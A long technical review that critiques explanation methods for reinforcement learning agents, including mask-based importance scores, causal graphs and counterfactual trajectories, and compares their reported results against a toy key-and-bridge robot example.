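One of the rival methods, "Value-max", ranks states by their value V(s). The paper attributes it to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both teams actually use gaps between Q-values. Beating Value-max therefore shows little about Q-value gaps, as with the similar comparison in *EDGE*'s supplement. LazyMDP, another rival, is the better test because it subtracts the average Q-value from the largest one, much as Huang and colleagues do. The comparison omits the gap used in HIGHLIGHTS, which is the largest Q-value minus the smallest.

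The table shows how many percentage points each agent's win rate fell when an attacker disturbed the 10% of steps each method ranked highest. The standard deviation over three repeats is in brackets.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 (3.4) | 0.4 (0.4) | 36.2 (1.2) | 84.9 (1.4) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 (0.6) | 14.8 (3.2) | 28.9 (1.2) | 35.9 (1.8) |
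| Connect 4 | 33.3 (1.6) | 26.3 (1.4) | 22.6 (1.4) | 35.4 (3.0) |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 (14.2) | 77.3 (5.7) | 72.0 (13.5) | 83.0 (7.2) |

StateMask is clearly ahead in the first two games, but its lead in the other two is within the variation between repeats. The original EDGE paper had reported a drop of 35.1 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass from attacking 30 steps, so the results evidently depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

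StateMask also has a built-in advantage, because it is trained with random replacement, which the test also uses to score it. The test catches only false alarms. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests of this kind tend to ignore critical moments that a method has missed. Disturbing the steps a method rates as unimportant would help to reveal these misses, and the survey by Cheng and colleagues describes this as the dual form of the usual test. StateMask's return errors are a version of this dual test, but there are no corresponding figures for the rival methods.

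The developers then used the explanations to repair agents by restarting lost games at the critical steps and continuing to train from there. Well-trained agents improved only slightly, and StateMask's largest gain in win rate was 2.47 points, in Tic-Tac-Toe. Half-trained agents improved much more, but the methods produced similar gains in Breakthrough, with 69.0 points for StateMask, 68.8 for LazyMDP and 65.8 for Value-max. The extra training therefore probably accounted for most of that improvement. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen restart points, which would have settled the question.

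Finally, a convenience sample of 41 people watched videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out, with the critical steps highlighted by each of the four methods, and picked the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask was chosen by 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method helps users understand an agent's policy better. But the survey measured agreement with what people already believed, so an explanation that correctly identified a surprising cause could have done badly.

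### When gains and losses cancel out

The mask learns from the combined effect of all its overrides, which creates a problem when some of them help the agent. Take the robot that always skips the key and always goes straight, for a return of 4. Overriding "skip" makes it take the key. Overriding "straight" makes it step off the bridge. If the mask always overrides the first choice and overrides the step on the bridge 30% of the time, the expected return is

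0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4

This equals the original return, so the gap is zero and the objective is fully satisfied. The mask gives the key an importance of 0, the same as the corridor, and the bridge an importance of 0.7. An owner who had hoped for 10 would conclude from this that the key room doesn't matter.

The bonus for overriding more steps makes this worse. A mask that overrides only the corridor, where no choice matters, also has a gap of zero, but it overrides one step in three. The misleading mask overrides an average of 2.3 steps in three, so it receives a larger bonus. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss important states when good and bad ones offset each other, and leave the problem to future work.

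They describe the offset as happening within a run, but it can also happen across runs because the objective uses the average return. For example, a mask that turns ten losses into wins and ten wins into losses changes twenty results but leaves the gap at zero.

Testing one step at a time avoids this kind of cancellation. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) defines the effect of an action as the expected return with that action minus the expected return with a random action in its place, leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. The effect is positive if the agent's choice helped and negative if it hurt. The table gives the corresponding change in the robot's return when somebody overrides a single step.

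| Step | Change with a different action | Change with any random action | How often the misleading mask overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | +6 | +3 | 100% |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Bridge | −14 | −9.33 | 30% |

The −14 applies to the owner who had feared −10, and the +6 to the owner who had hoped for 10. If we keep only the absolute sizes, 14 and 6, both steps look important, but we can't tell that the robot was right at one and wrong at the other. StateMask discards the sign. In a lost game of Connect 4, it highlighted the losing player's second-to-last move, but its developers had to analyse the board themselves to find that a different column would have left that player with a chance.

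In twenty MiniGrid environments with lava, McNamee and Chockler found that pruned policies based on their ranking performed about as well as those based on fault localisation, but no better. They acknowledge that a single-step test can't detect decisions that matter only in combination. Suppose a robot always takes the key, and the corridor contains a spare that it would pick up if its gripper were empty. Preventing it from taking the first key doesn't lower its score, because it takes the spare, and preventing it from taking the spare doesn't either, because it already has a key. Both steps get an effect of 0, although blocking both would lower the score by 6 points. A mask could override one of the steps but not both, so it would arbitrarily mark one as important and the other as unimportant.

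Grushin and colleagues override several consecutive steps instead. They define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of return if the agent takes n random actions from there and then goes back to its policy. For the robot beside the key, the criticality is −3 for one random action, which means an average gain of 3 points. For three random actions it is +8.33, because the robot takes the third one on the bridge. So the same moment can look like a missed opportunity or a serious danger, depending on n.

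### Using the mask to retrain an agent

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the mask's training by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than following the policy. The masked agent then can't outperform the original, so minimising the gap between their returns is the same as maximising the masked agent's return. Ordinary proximal policy optimisation can do this, with a small bonus for each step that the mask overrides. Training took 16.8% less time than StateMask's on average, and the fidelity scores were similar.

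But this assumption fails where an agent makes a mistake. Beside the key, a random action is worth 7 on average and the robot's choice is worth 4. A mask that maximises the return will therefore override the robot there and label the key unimportant. The supplement to *StateMask* had already tested nearly the same design on agents that performed below their best, the kind RICE is meant to improve, and found poor fidelity. In Breakthrough, the return error was 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for the original objective.

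To improve an agent, RICE starts some training episodes at the normal beginning and others at the most critical state of a recent run. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. An experiment with an agent that alters malware to evade a detector showed that the mixture is important. Before retraining, the agent succeeded in 33.8% of runs. After retraining only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of runs that started from such states, but only 36.2% of runs from the normal beginning. Mixing the starting points raised the success rate from the normal beginning to 58.4%, and adding the reward for exploring raised it to 68.2%.

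The paper also includes the comparison missing from *StateMask*, with restart points chosen at random. Higher final rewards are better in all four tasks.

| Task | Before retraining | Random restart points | RICE's restart points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
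| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |

In the two robot tasks, random restart points gave most of the benefit (86% of the gain for Hopper and 94% for HalfCheetah). Using the explanation to choose restart points made more of a difference in driving and network defence. This is decent evidence that the mask finds useful places to practise, but these aren't necessarily places where the agent makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues note that a state can be critical even though the agent already takes the best action there, and the bridge is one such state. A robot that restarts on the bridge has already walked past the key, so it can only learn to take the key in episodes that start from the beginning.

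### Masks for several agents

StateMask explains one agent at a time and treats any others as part of the environment. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives each agent its own mask. An agent follows its policy when its mask's output is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. Every 50 steps, the system sends the highest-scoring states to all the agents, which then avoid testing similar states again. The largest team in the experiments had four agents.

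MAGIC-MASK trains the policies and the masks together. The explanation process therefore helps shape the agent being explained, so the method isn't post-hoc. The basic training loss only pushes the mask's average output towards 0.5 and doesn't involve the reward. The algorithm adds terms for preserving the reward, but the paper gives no formula for them. The meaning of "several agents" also varies between experiments. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so no agent's mistake can affect another.

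The reported results favour MAGIC-MASK on every measure, but they are difficult to trust. When random actions replaced the agent's own at the critical steps in Pong, the reward fell by 15.1% with MAGIC-MASK and 12.4% with StateMask. Maliha and Hougen say that a larger fall means a better explanation, but then praise their method for having the smallest fall, when it had the largest. If a larger fall is better, MAGIC-MASK did do better, though the agents compared were trained differently. It would also be a remarkable coincidence for StateMask to have the same scores, to two decimal places, for policy change (0.12) and agreement between agents (0.78) in a board game, a card game, Pong and a driving task, as reported.

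### Why random actions, and at what cost

A random action works for any agent and requires no knowledge of the task. But someone who asks why the robot earned 4 usually has a particular alternative in mind, such as taking the key. For this reason, Pouget and colleagues let the user choose the default action. For a car, they suggest using driving straight ahead as the default and asking which decisions most influenced whether the car crashed.

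The choice of default action can determine the result. In one of their MiniGrid heat maps, states where the agent turned scored as more important than those where it walked straight. The default was to repeat the previous action, which the agent would have done anyway on a straight path, so those steps could hardly have scored high. They report that switching the default to random actions made little difference in most games, but the share of steps that had to follow the original policy rose from 42% to 96% in Pong and from 22% to 61% in CartPole.

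Even the definition of a random action varies. StateMask excludes the action the agent chose, while Grushin and colleagues allow it, so the table above has two numbers for the bridge. For complex bodies, almost any random action may be harmful. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass has 17 continuous controls, and random commands can make it fall at many points in the race. When the attacker disturbed 30% of the runner's steps, the runner's win rate fell by about 62 points whether StateMask, LazyMDP or Value-max had chosen the steps. A stumble can also leave the agent in a position it never met in training. Some of the lost return then reflects how badly the policy recovers rather than how much the original decision mattered.

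All these methods need a simulator, or a real environment in which random actions are acceptable. Training a mask takes a lot of computation. StateMask needed 20 million training steps for You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million for StarCraft II, and the masks for the driving agent in *RICE* took about 25 to 30 hours to train. Once trained, a mask can score a new recording quickly, because it processes each state only once.

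Measuring the effect of each step directly takes more computation for every run. With six possible actions, there are about 60 million sequences of ten actions, so Grushin and colleagues sample from them. They also stop each rollout early, because discounting makes distant rewards count for little. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 459 steps leaves out about 1% of the expected effect. Even so, 100 rollouts from every step of a 1,000-step episode would take about 46 million simulated steps.

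They therefore use the slow measurement to calibrate a fast one. They work out from many examples how the true criticality relates to a score that the agent can compute instantly, such as the difference between its preferences for the best and worst actions. This gives a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent could take before the expected loss is likely to exceed a limit the user sets. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so a supervisor could have caught nearly half the losses by watching only those moments.

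The measurement requires a simulator that can save and reload its state, or one where the same actions always lead to the same states, so that the investigator can replay the recorded actions from the beginning. The method can't estimate criticality in an environment that involves chance and can't be reset, such as most real buildings.

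## Causal models that link actions to rewards

Overriding the robot's choice beside the key can show that the choice is worth 6 points, but not how the key leads to those points. An owner who has never seen the building still wouldn't know about the door. Some researchers therefore model the whole causal chain from an action to the reward and base their explanations on that model.

### Graphs whose arrows carry actions

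*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model whose arrows are labelled with actions. A variable can therefore have several equations, one for each action that affects it.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. The graph has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and allied units. It ends in the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which the agent is rewarded for. Arrows labelled "train marines" run from depots and barracks to allied units, because these buildings affect the number of units only when the agent trains marines.

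A person draws the graph. While the agent trains, the system stores every step the agent takes and fits the equations to these steps by regression. A step in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equation for building depots, which predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

To answer "why build a supply depot?", the system follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots allow more units, which destroy more of the enemy. Long chains would overwhelm people, so the system includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the reward, and the reward itself.

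The system answers a "why not" question by comparing the actual state with a constructed one in which the other action would have been the right choice. Suppose the agent builds a depot when it has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. In the paper's example, the constructed state is the same except that it has 3 depots, so the explanation is that the agent was short of depots. A template turns this into a statement that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

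The sentence leaves out both numbers, and it isn't clear where the 3 comes from. Under the formal definition, the system should simulate the effects of building barracks, but building barracks doesn't produce depots. Madumal and colleagues describe the 3 only informally, as an optimal value.

### Why take the key?

The robot needs a graph with just three variables: whether it has the key, which exit it uses, and the reward.

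| Action | Variable it affects | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | Has the key | Yes |
| Skip the key | Has the key | No |
| Go straight on the bridge | Exit | Door with the key, side exit without it |
| Step to the side | Exit | None |

The exit determines the reward, and the corridor needs no arrows.

If the robot's owner asks why it took the key, the system follows the causal chain from taking the key to having it, leaving through the door and earning 10 points. It answers that the robot took the key in order to have it, because the goal is to leave through the door. If she asks why the robot didn't skip the key, the system contrasts leaving through the door for 10 points with leaving through the side exit for 4, which an importance score could not show.

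The template works less well for the robot that skipped the key. If a user asked why the robot didn't take the key, the system would answer that skipping it is more desirable because the goal is to leave by the side exit. That is false, since the door gives a larger reward. The template assumes that the agent chose well, so it presents a mistake as a goal. It would also be misleading for the clumsy robot, which does better without the key. If that robot took the key, the system would still answer that the robot's goal is to reach the door.

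### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues reasoned that a model is useless to people if it can't predict what the agent will do next. For each equation, they calculated how much the associated action would change the equation's variable, then predicted that the agent would take the action with the largest change. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% in BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task whose continuous controls the model can't handle accurately.

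This rule doesn't use data on which actions the agent prefers. When a robot is beside the key, taking the key changes a variable and skipping it changes nothing, so the rule predicts "take" for every robot, including one that never takes it. The rule's high score in StarCraft II shows that the agent there usually takes the action with the largest effect, but other agents may not.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the agent's actions. They divided 120 people recruited online into four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent, and the three groups with explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

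| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| More detailed version of the model | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

People given the standard version scored significantly higher than those given the video alone (p = 0.006) and those given the list of variables (p = 0.034), but people given the detailed version did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the two groups without causal explanations had learned very little. Even the people who received causal explanations were far from a perfect score.

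Participants also rated the standard explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of variables, but not easier to understand. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to trust it, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

### The world's response and the agent's reason

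The equations in an action influence model describe how actions affect the environment, which may not explain why the network chose them. Suppose two robots both take a key, one because it learned that the key opens the door and the other because it picks up anything shiny. They move through the same building, so they have the same graph, and the system gives the same explanation for both. An investigator could tell them apart by replacing the key with a shiny spoon, but nothing in the graph would lead her to try this.

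The same researchers concede in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that their original explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

One possible defence is that training reinforces actions because of their consequences. If the shiny-object robot often reached the door during training, the door helps explain the habit, even if the robot's network responds only to the shine. But the graph doesn't contain the training history. The robot might have picked up the habit in another building, or by chance, like a robot that always walks on the left.

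The follow-up's solution is to fit a small decision tree to the agent's recorded choices. The tree has no more leaves than the agent has actions, so a person can read it. As the table shows, the tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the action influence model in all six tasks, though only barely in Lunar Lander.

| Task | Action influence model (best regression method) | Small decision tree |
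|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cart Pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree is trained on the agent's choices, so there is more reason to think it describes the policy. However, the explanation drops any variable in the tree that doesn't lie on the hand-drawn chain from the action to the reward, on the grounds that such variables are causally irrelevant. Suppose the robot takes the key only when the ceiling light is on. The tree would include the light, but the explanation would leave it out because the light doesn't help to open the door, and an investigator looking for such quirks would miss this one.

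The follow-up adds the agent's likely next move to each explanation. The researchers had asked 30 people to explain an agent's behaviour in their own words, and many of the 240 explanations referred to a future action. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm wets a road, which enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident. A recurrent network predicts the later action, so the answer to "why train a marine?" might be that the agent has fewer units than the optimal 18 and that training one enables an attack.

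In a study with 90 people, these *distal explanations* led to more correct predictions than no explanation in all three test scenarios. They did significantly better than the original causal explanations in only one scenario, where participants worked with the agent and chose their own next action. There, 81% of answers were correct with distal explanations, 50% with the original ones and 46% with none. Knowing what an action enables is presumably most useful to someone who has to prepare for the next action.

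### Putting the policy into the graph

Another response to the objection is to include the agent's decision as a variable with causes of its own. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, do this to measure how much each feature of a state affects the action. They raise one feature by a small amount δ, let the change spread to the other features, keep the chance elements as they were, and calculate

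importance = |new action − actual action| / δ

Suppose a controller waters a field by an amount equal to the crop's weight plus half the humidity, and one extra unit of humidity adds 0.8 units of crop weight. Changing only the humidity reading would give humidity an importance of 0.5. Letting the crop respond as well would give 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. In their own irrigation example, Wang and colleagues could also score rainfall, which the policy doesn't observe, because rainfall affects variables it does observe.

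This total effect can differ from what the controller uses. In another example, a car decides when to brake based only on its distance from the end of the road. Wang and colleagues' method gives the distance from the start the same peak importance, 0.502, because moving the car changes both distances. They consider this an advantage over methods that would score the distance from the start as zero. The score is right for someone asking which changes in the world would have altered the braking, but it would mislead an engineer checking which sensor the controller relies on.

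The method can also measure how past states and actions affect the current choice. It does this by joining copies of the graph, one for each time step. In Blackjack, more recent actions mattered more. But raising the player's total by one point usually left the decision to draw or stop unchanged, so the total often scored zero even though it clearly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second version that measures the change in the Q-value. This version can score a feature as important even when it doesn't affect the action. Crop pests, for example, reduce the harvest, and therefore the Q-value, even if they have no effect on how much the controller waters.

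The most direct test is to change something the policy receives and see whether it chooses differently. Researchers can do this with language-model agents by editing their written reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different action, then made the agent choose immediately. The agent gave the new action a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the original one. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. These experiments provide evidence about the choice itself, but not about whether the action was a good idea.

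### Learning the graph from experience

Saulières identifies the hand-drawn graph as the weakness of Madumal and colleagues' approach. Someone has to know the environment well enough to draw the graph, and often no one does when an agent's behaviour needs explaining.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from recorded steps. Causes come before effects, so every arrow runs from a variable in the current state or action to a variable in the next state. The method draws an arrow if the current variable still helps to predict the later one when all the other current variables are known. A neural network then fits the equations and learns how strongly each arrow matters under a given action, including continuous actions.

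To explain an action, the method simulates the most likely next few steps, using the agent's own policy for the later actions, and highlights the paths that lead to rewards. This improves the explanation for a robot that falls in most of the runs in which it carries the key, because the chain from "take" then ends at −10. But if the robot crosses safely 60% of the time, the chain ends at the door with 10 points, even though taking the key is worth only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average, less than the 4 for skipping it.

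Yu and colleagues tested the method on a StarCraft II task in which the agent earns a point for every marine it trains. The learned graph correctly included the rules that barracks require a depot and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. In an artificial environment built to contain misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. A version that skipped the search for arrows and used only the learned strengths identified 90.0%. In the StarCraft II task, that version also produced a chain in which the number of supply depots naturally increases over time.

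One reply to the central objection is to train the agent on simulations from the same causal model that later explains it. Agents trained this way learned about as well as those trained with less readable models. The explanation then describes the simulated world in which the agent practised, though the policy is still a separate network that may respond to something else. The causal model can also be wrong. The StarCraft II graph had no arrow from workers to money, even though workers collect the money, because the agent had rarely tried building more of them. An agent trained in this model would find no benefit in extra workers, and the model's explanations would leave them out too, so the agent and the explanations would agree but both be wrong about the game.

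In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that labelling arrows with actions doesn't suit games in which a player commands many units at once. For example, an arrow showing that attacking units damage the enemy's base is always present and shows nothing that a viewer couldn't see by watching the game. Their graphs instead connect quantities chosen by experts, such as the number of each kind of unit. For every pair, a statistical model estimates how one quantity affects the change in the other, with the rest held fixed. The method keeps an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. On 14 variables from the strategy game MicroRTS, the method took half a second, while two standard causal discovery algorithms took 7 and 21 seconds.

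Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as substitutes that match the policy's behaviour, not its internal computations. The graphs predicted the agent's actions more accurately than a decision tree in MicroRTS (86.0% against 80.3%), but slightly less accurately in Cart Pole (91.4% against 94.1%). These tests used only steps for which the method had found at least one cause of the action. In a small study with eight experienced players, all eight predictions made with the graphs were correct, compared with four of eight made without them.

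### What discovery has to assume

A hidden common cause can add a false arrow to a learned graph, just as it can distort fitted weights. Whether a cause is hidden depends on who is learning. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of an ice hockey player whose health affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores. The player knows how she feels and can account for it, but her coach can't.

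They prove that if a log contains all the direct causes of the agent's action, then

P(reward | state, action) = P(reward | state, do(action))

so an investigator can estimate average causal effects by counting. This holds for an agent learning from its own experience, and for games like Go in which everyone sees the whole board. It can fail when someone studies recordings of an agent that saw more than the log contains. Even a complete log doesn't settle what would have happened in a particular run whose result is already known. *WhatIf* (2026), which deals with robots that handle objects, describes two models that give identical predictions for every forced action but disagree about such cases.

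A hidden common cause can lead to a fluent but false explanation. In the pooled logs of the two robot versions, every robot that walked on the left had the key. If the log doesn't record the key, a discovery method will draw an arrow from the side of the corridor to the exit. The resulting equation, in which walking on the left leads to the door, will fit every recorded run exactly. The system will then explain that the robot walked on the left in order to leave through the door. Testing the model on more recordings of the same robots wouldn't expose the mistake, but forcing the robots to walk on the left would, because the ones without the key would still leave by the side exit.

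The actions must also vary enough. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* cites research showing that narrow exploration can reinforce misleading correlations. It can also leave arrows out. A robot that always goes straight on the bridge will get a graph with no arrow from that choice, just as the bridge got no weight in the fitted sum. A missing arrow may therefore reflect too little variation rather than no effect. When Yu and colleagues found no cause for the lander coming to rest, they concluded that resting wasn't important to the policy. But they also noted that the policy had provided too few opportunities to reveal the causes, which is enough to explain the result.

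Finally, the variables have to be well chosen, and adding more isn't always safer. Suppose the log records both whether the robot has the key and the weight in its gripper, which is higher only when it has the key. Once either is known, the other doesn't help predict the exit. Yu and colleagues' test would then reject both arrows, and the graph would show that the key has no effect. Leaving out a variable can be just as harmful. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time when they fit their models, because otherwise things that tend to happen at the same stage of a game could appear to cause each other.

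### Perturbing actions to find a single cause

An investigator with a simulator can create the variation herself. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each of the agent's actions and observe how the total reward changes. They want to know what makes the policy succeed or fail, not why the agent chose an action, so the central objection doesn't apply.

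Their method compresses a whole episode into two numbers, the total reward Y and a single cause Z, linked by

Y = αZ + constant + noise

It learns one function that calculates Z from the states and actions, and another that calculates how far a given set of shifts should move Z. The two functions should be consistent, so that shifting the actions, running the episode and then calculating Z and Y gives the same distribution as calculating Z for ordinary episodes and moving it directly. The function for Z is a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time step, which keeps the result readable. A person can view these contributions as heat maps that show which values, at which moments, go with high or low rewards.

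Flexible functions often fit the same data in many different ways, and each would be a different explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that under certain conditions only one is possible, apart from changes of scale and starting point. Suppose two versions of Z both match the average reward for every possible shift *i*. Their difference *d*, written as a function of the noise *u* in the states and actions, must then average to zero under every shift:

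∫ p(u − i) d(u) du = 0

where p is the probability density of the noise. A Fourier transform turns the left-hand side into a product of two functions, one for p and one for d. If the transform of p is never zero, the transform of d must be zero everywhere, so the two versions are the same.

The theorem requires additive noise in each variable, independent noise in the rewards, a nonzero α, and a version of Z exactly consistent for every possible shift. Kekić and colleagues show that such a Z exists for one family of models, but a real agent may not have one. They also conjecture that if the shifts don't cover the full range, infinitely many versions of Z can satisfy their main training objective. To make this less likely, they add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve. The theorem therefore supports the method in principle but doesn't guarantee that a particular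 heat map is the only possible one.

The method found unexpected faults. One agent learned to swing a pendulum upright, a task that is the same in both directions, but it performed better clockwise than anticlockwise. A simpler version of the method, which could only give each variable a positive or negative weight at each step, did not reveal this asymmetry. Another agent let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the heat map for the shifts correctly showed which way it should have pushed.

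The most complex test used a simulated robot arm that returns table-tennis balls. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net were harder to return. The researchers checked the findings about the balls against 400 missed balls, most of which passed above the racket or on its outer side.

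The researchers randomised the shifts to the actions, so the measured effects of those shifts are causal. They didn't set the arm's position or the ball's path, so the findings about those may only be correlations. An early swing may lower the reward, but the arm may also swing early because the ball is difficult, and the heat map for the arm can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also needed 10 million episodes (100,000 different sets of shifts with 100 episodes each), which took about 3,400 hours of processor time to simulate.

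## Comparing a run with what would have happened otherwise

Kekić and colleagues needed millions of episodes to explain how a policy succeeds or fails in general. Someone investigating a single run usually wants to know how that run would have gone if the agent had acted differently at one point. Action influence models derive the answer from a graph. Other methods produce the alternative run, so a person can watch it or compare its return with that of the recorded run. Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence. Some take the alternative from the user's question, while others search for it.

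### Simulating the user's alternative

Suppose the robot's owner asks why it skipped the key instead of taking it and keeping to the right of the corridor. To answer questions of this kind, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's alternative into a policy that they can simulate. They add a bonus, Q_I, to the agent's Q-values for the actions that the user named:

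Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The bonus is large enough to make the agent prefer those actions, but it fades with distance from the state the user asked about. Its weight is e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. At a distance of σ the weight is 37%, and at 3σ it is almost zero. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour.

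The method simulates both policies with a model of the environment, which may be learned. It translates the results into concepts the designers defined, such as "next to a trap", and reports the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other. In the robot example, the robot would leave by the side exit under one policy and through the door under the other. When chance affects what happens next, the method can follow the most probable outcome at each step, which again leaves out any unlikely fall.

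In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of sample explanations for a small grid world with traps and a monster. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was usually obvious in this task. The survey did not measure how well people understood the agent.

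### Showing the alternative on video

In COViz, the method of Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, people watch both outcomes at once. At every state of a simulated run, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for a few steps (seven in the experiments), and then returns to the original state. In the driving simulator they used, a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone. To select a few states for a summary, the method compares where the two paths end:

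importance = |V(last state of the actual path) − V(last state of the alternative path)|

V is the agent's own estimate of a state's value. Amitai and colleagues had also tried selecting states by the gap between Q-values, but the two paths were then almost identical, because the agent strongly preferred its original plan in those states and returned to it immediately after the forced action. They suggest forcing several alternative actions in a row to avoid this problem.

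COViz was tested on three driving agents that gave different weights to speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two goals an agent weighted more heavily. Some saw reward bars, a chart that splits an action's Q-value into the part expected from each goal.

| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
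| Clips of the agent only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with the other method worked significantly better than either method alone in both studies. Amitai and colleagues describe each method alone as better than random, but guessing between two goals should give about 50% accuracy, and only the combination did better than that. Participants didn't notice how much the combination helped. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz alone first and 53% ranked the combination last.

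The alternative can also come from another agent. Suppose two robots both cross the bridge safely, but only one takes the key. HIGHLIGHTS would probably show each robot on the bridge, where the value gap is largest and they behave the same way. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) instead looks for states where two agents choose different actions. One agent leads, and at each state the program checks what the other would do. When they differ, the program lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, saves the clip, and returns to the point where they split. It then repeats the whole process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which states come up.

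The two agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the method rescales each set to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two agents' values for each state and ranks disagreements by how much this sum differs between the two end points. If one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both soon reach the same position, the disagreement scores low.

In the first user study, 74 people saw pairs of Frogger agents and picked the better agent in each pair. The pairs were drawn from three agents that averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, participants were right significantly more often with the disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.018 for the pair with the weakest result). A single HIGHLIGHTS clip of the best agent hopping between logs apparently convinced some viewers that it was indecisive. In the second study, 45 people compared driving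 agents with different goals, and the results were less clear. The disagreement clips did significantly better for one pair of agents (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

### Starting from unusual states

COViz and the disagreement method start from states that an agent reaches by itself. If a robot always skips the key, those states don't show how it would walk while carrying it. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, use a second policy to steer the agent to an unusual state, then return control to the original policy and record what it does. The second policy uses ordinary actions, so it reaches only states that are possible in the environment. In the robot example, the second policy could pick up the key and then let the original policy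 cross the bridge. A few such runs would expose the clumsy robot.

Frost and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four rooms. Participants watched ten clips of an agent that had learned to reach its goal from one room. They then saw the agent in another room, where it usually failed, and had to pick its actual behaviour from three recordings.

| Clips | Picked the right recording (10 people each) | Predicted success or failure (17 to 21 people each) |
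|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states (lowest entropy) | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Unusual states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The improvement in the first task was significant, but 36.4% is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The other two groups had never seen the agent start from the new room and presumably expected it to succeed there too. The differences in the second task were not significant. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "failure" would have scored about 75%, better than any of the groups.

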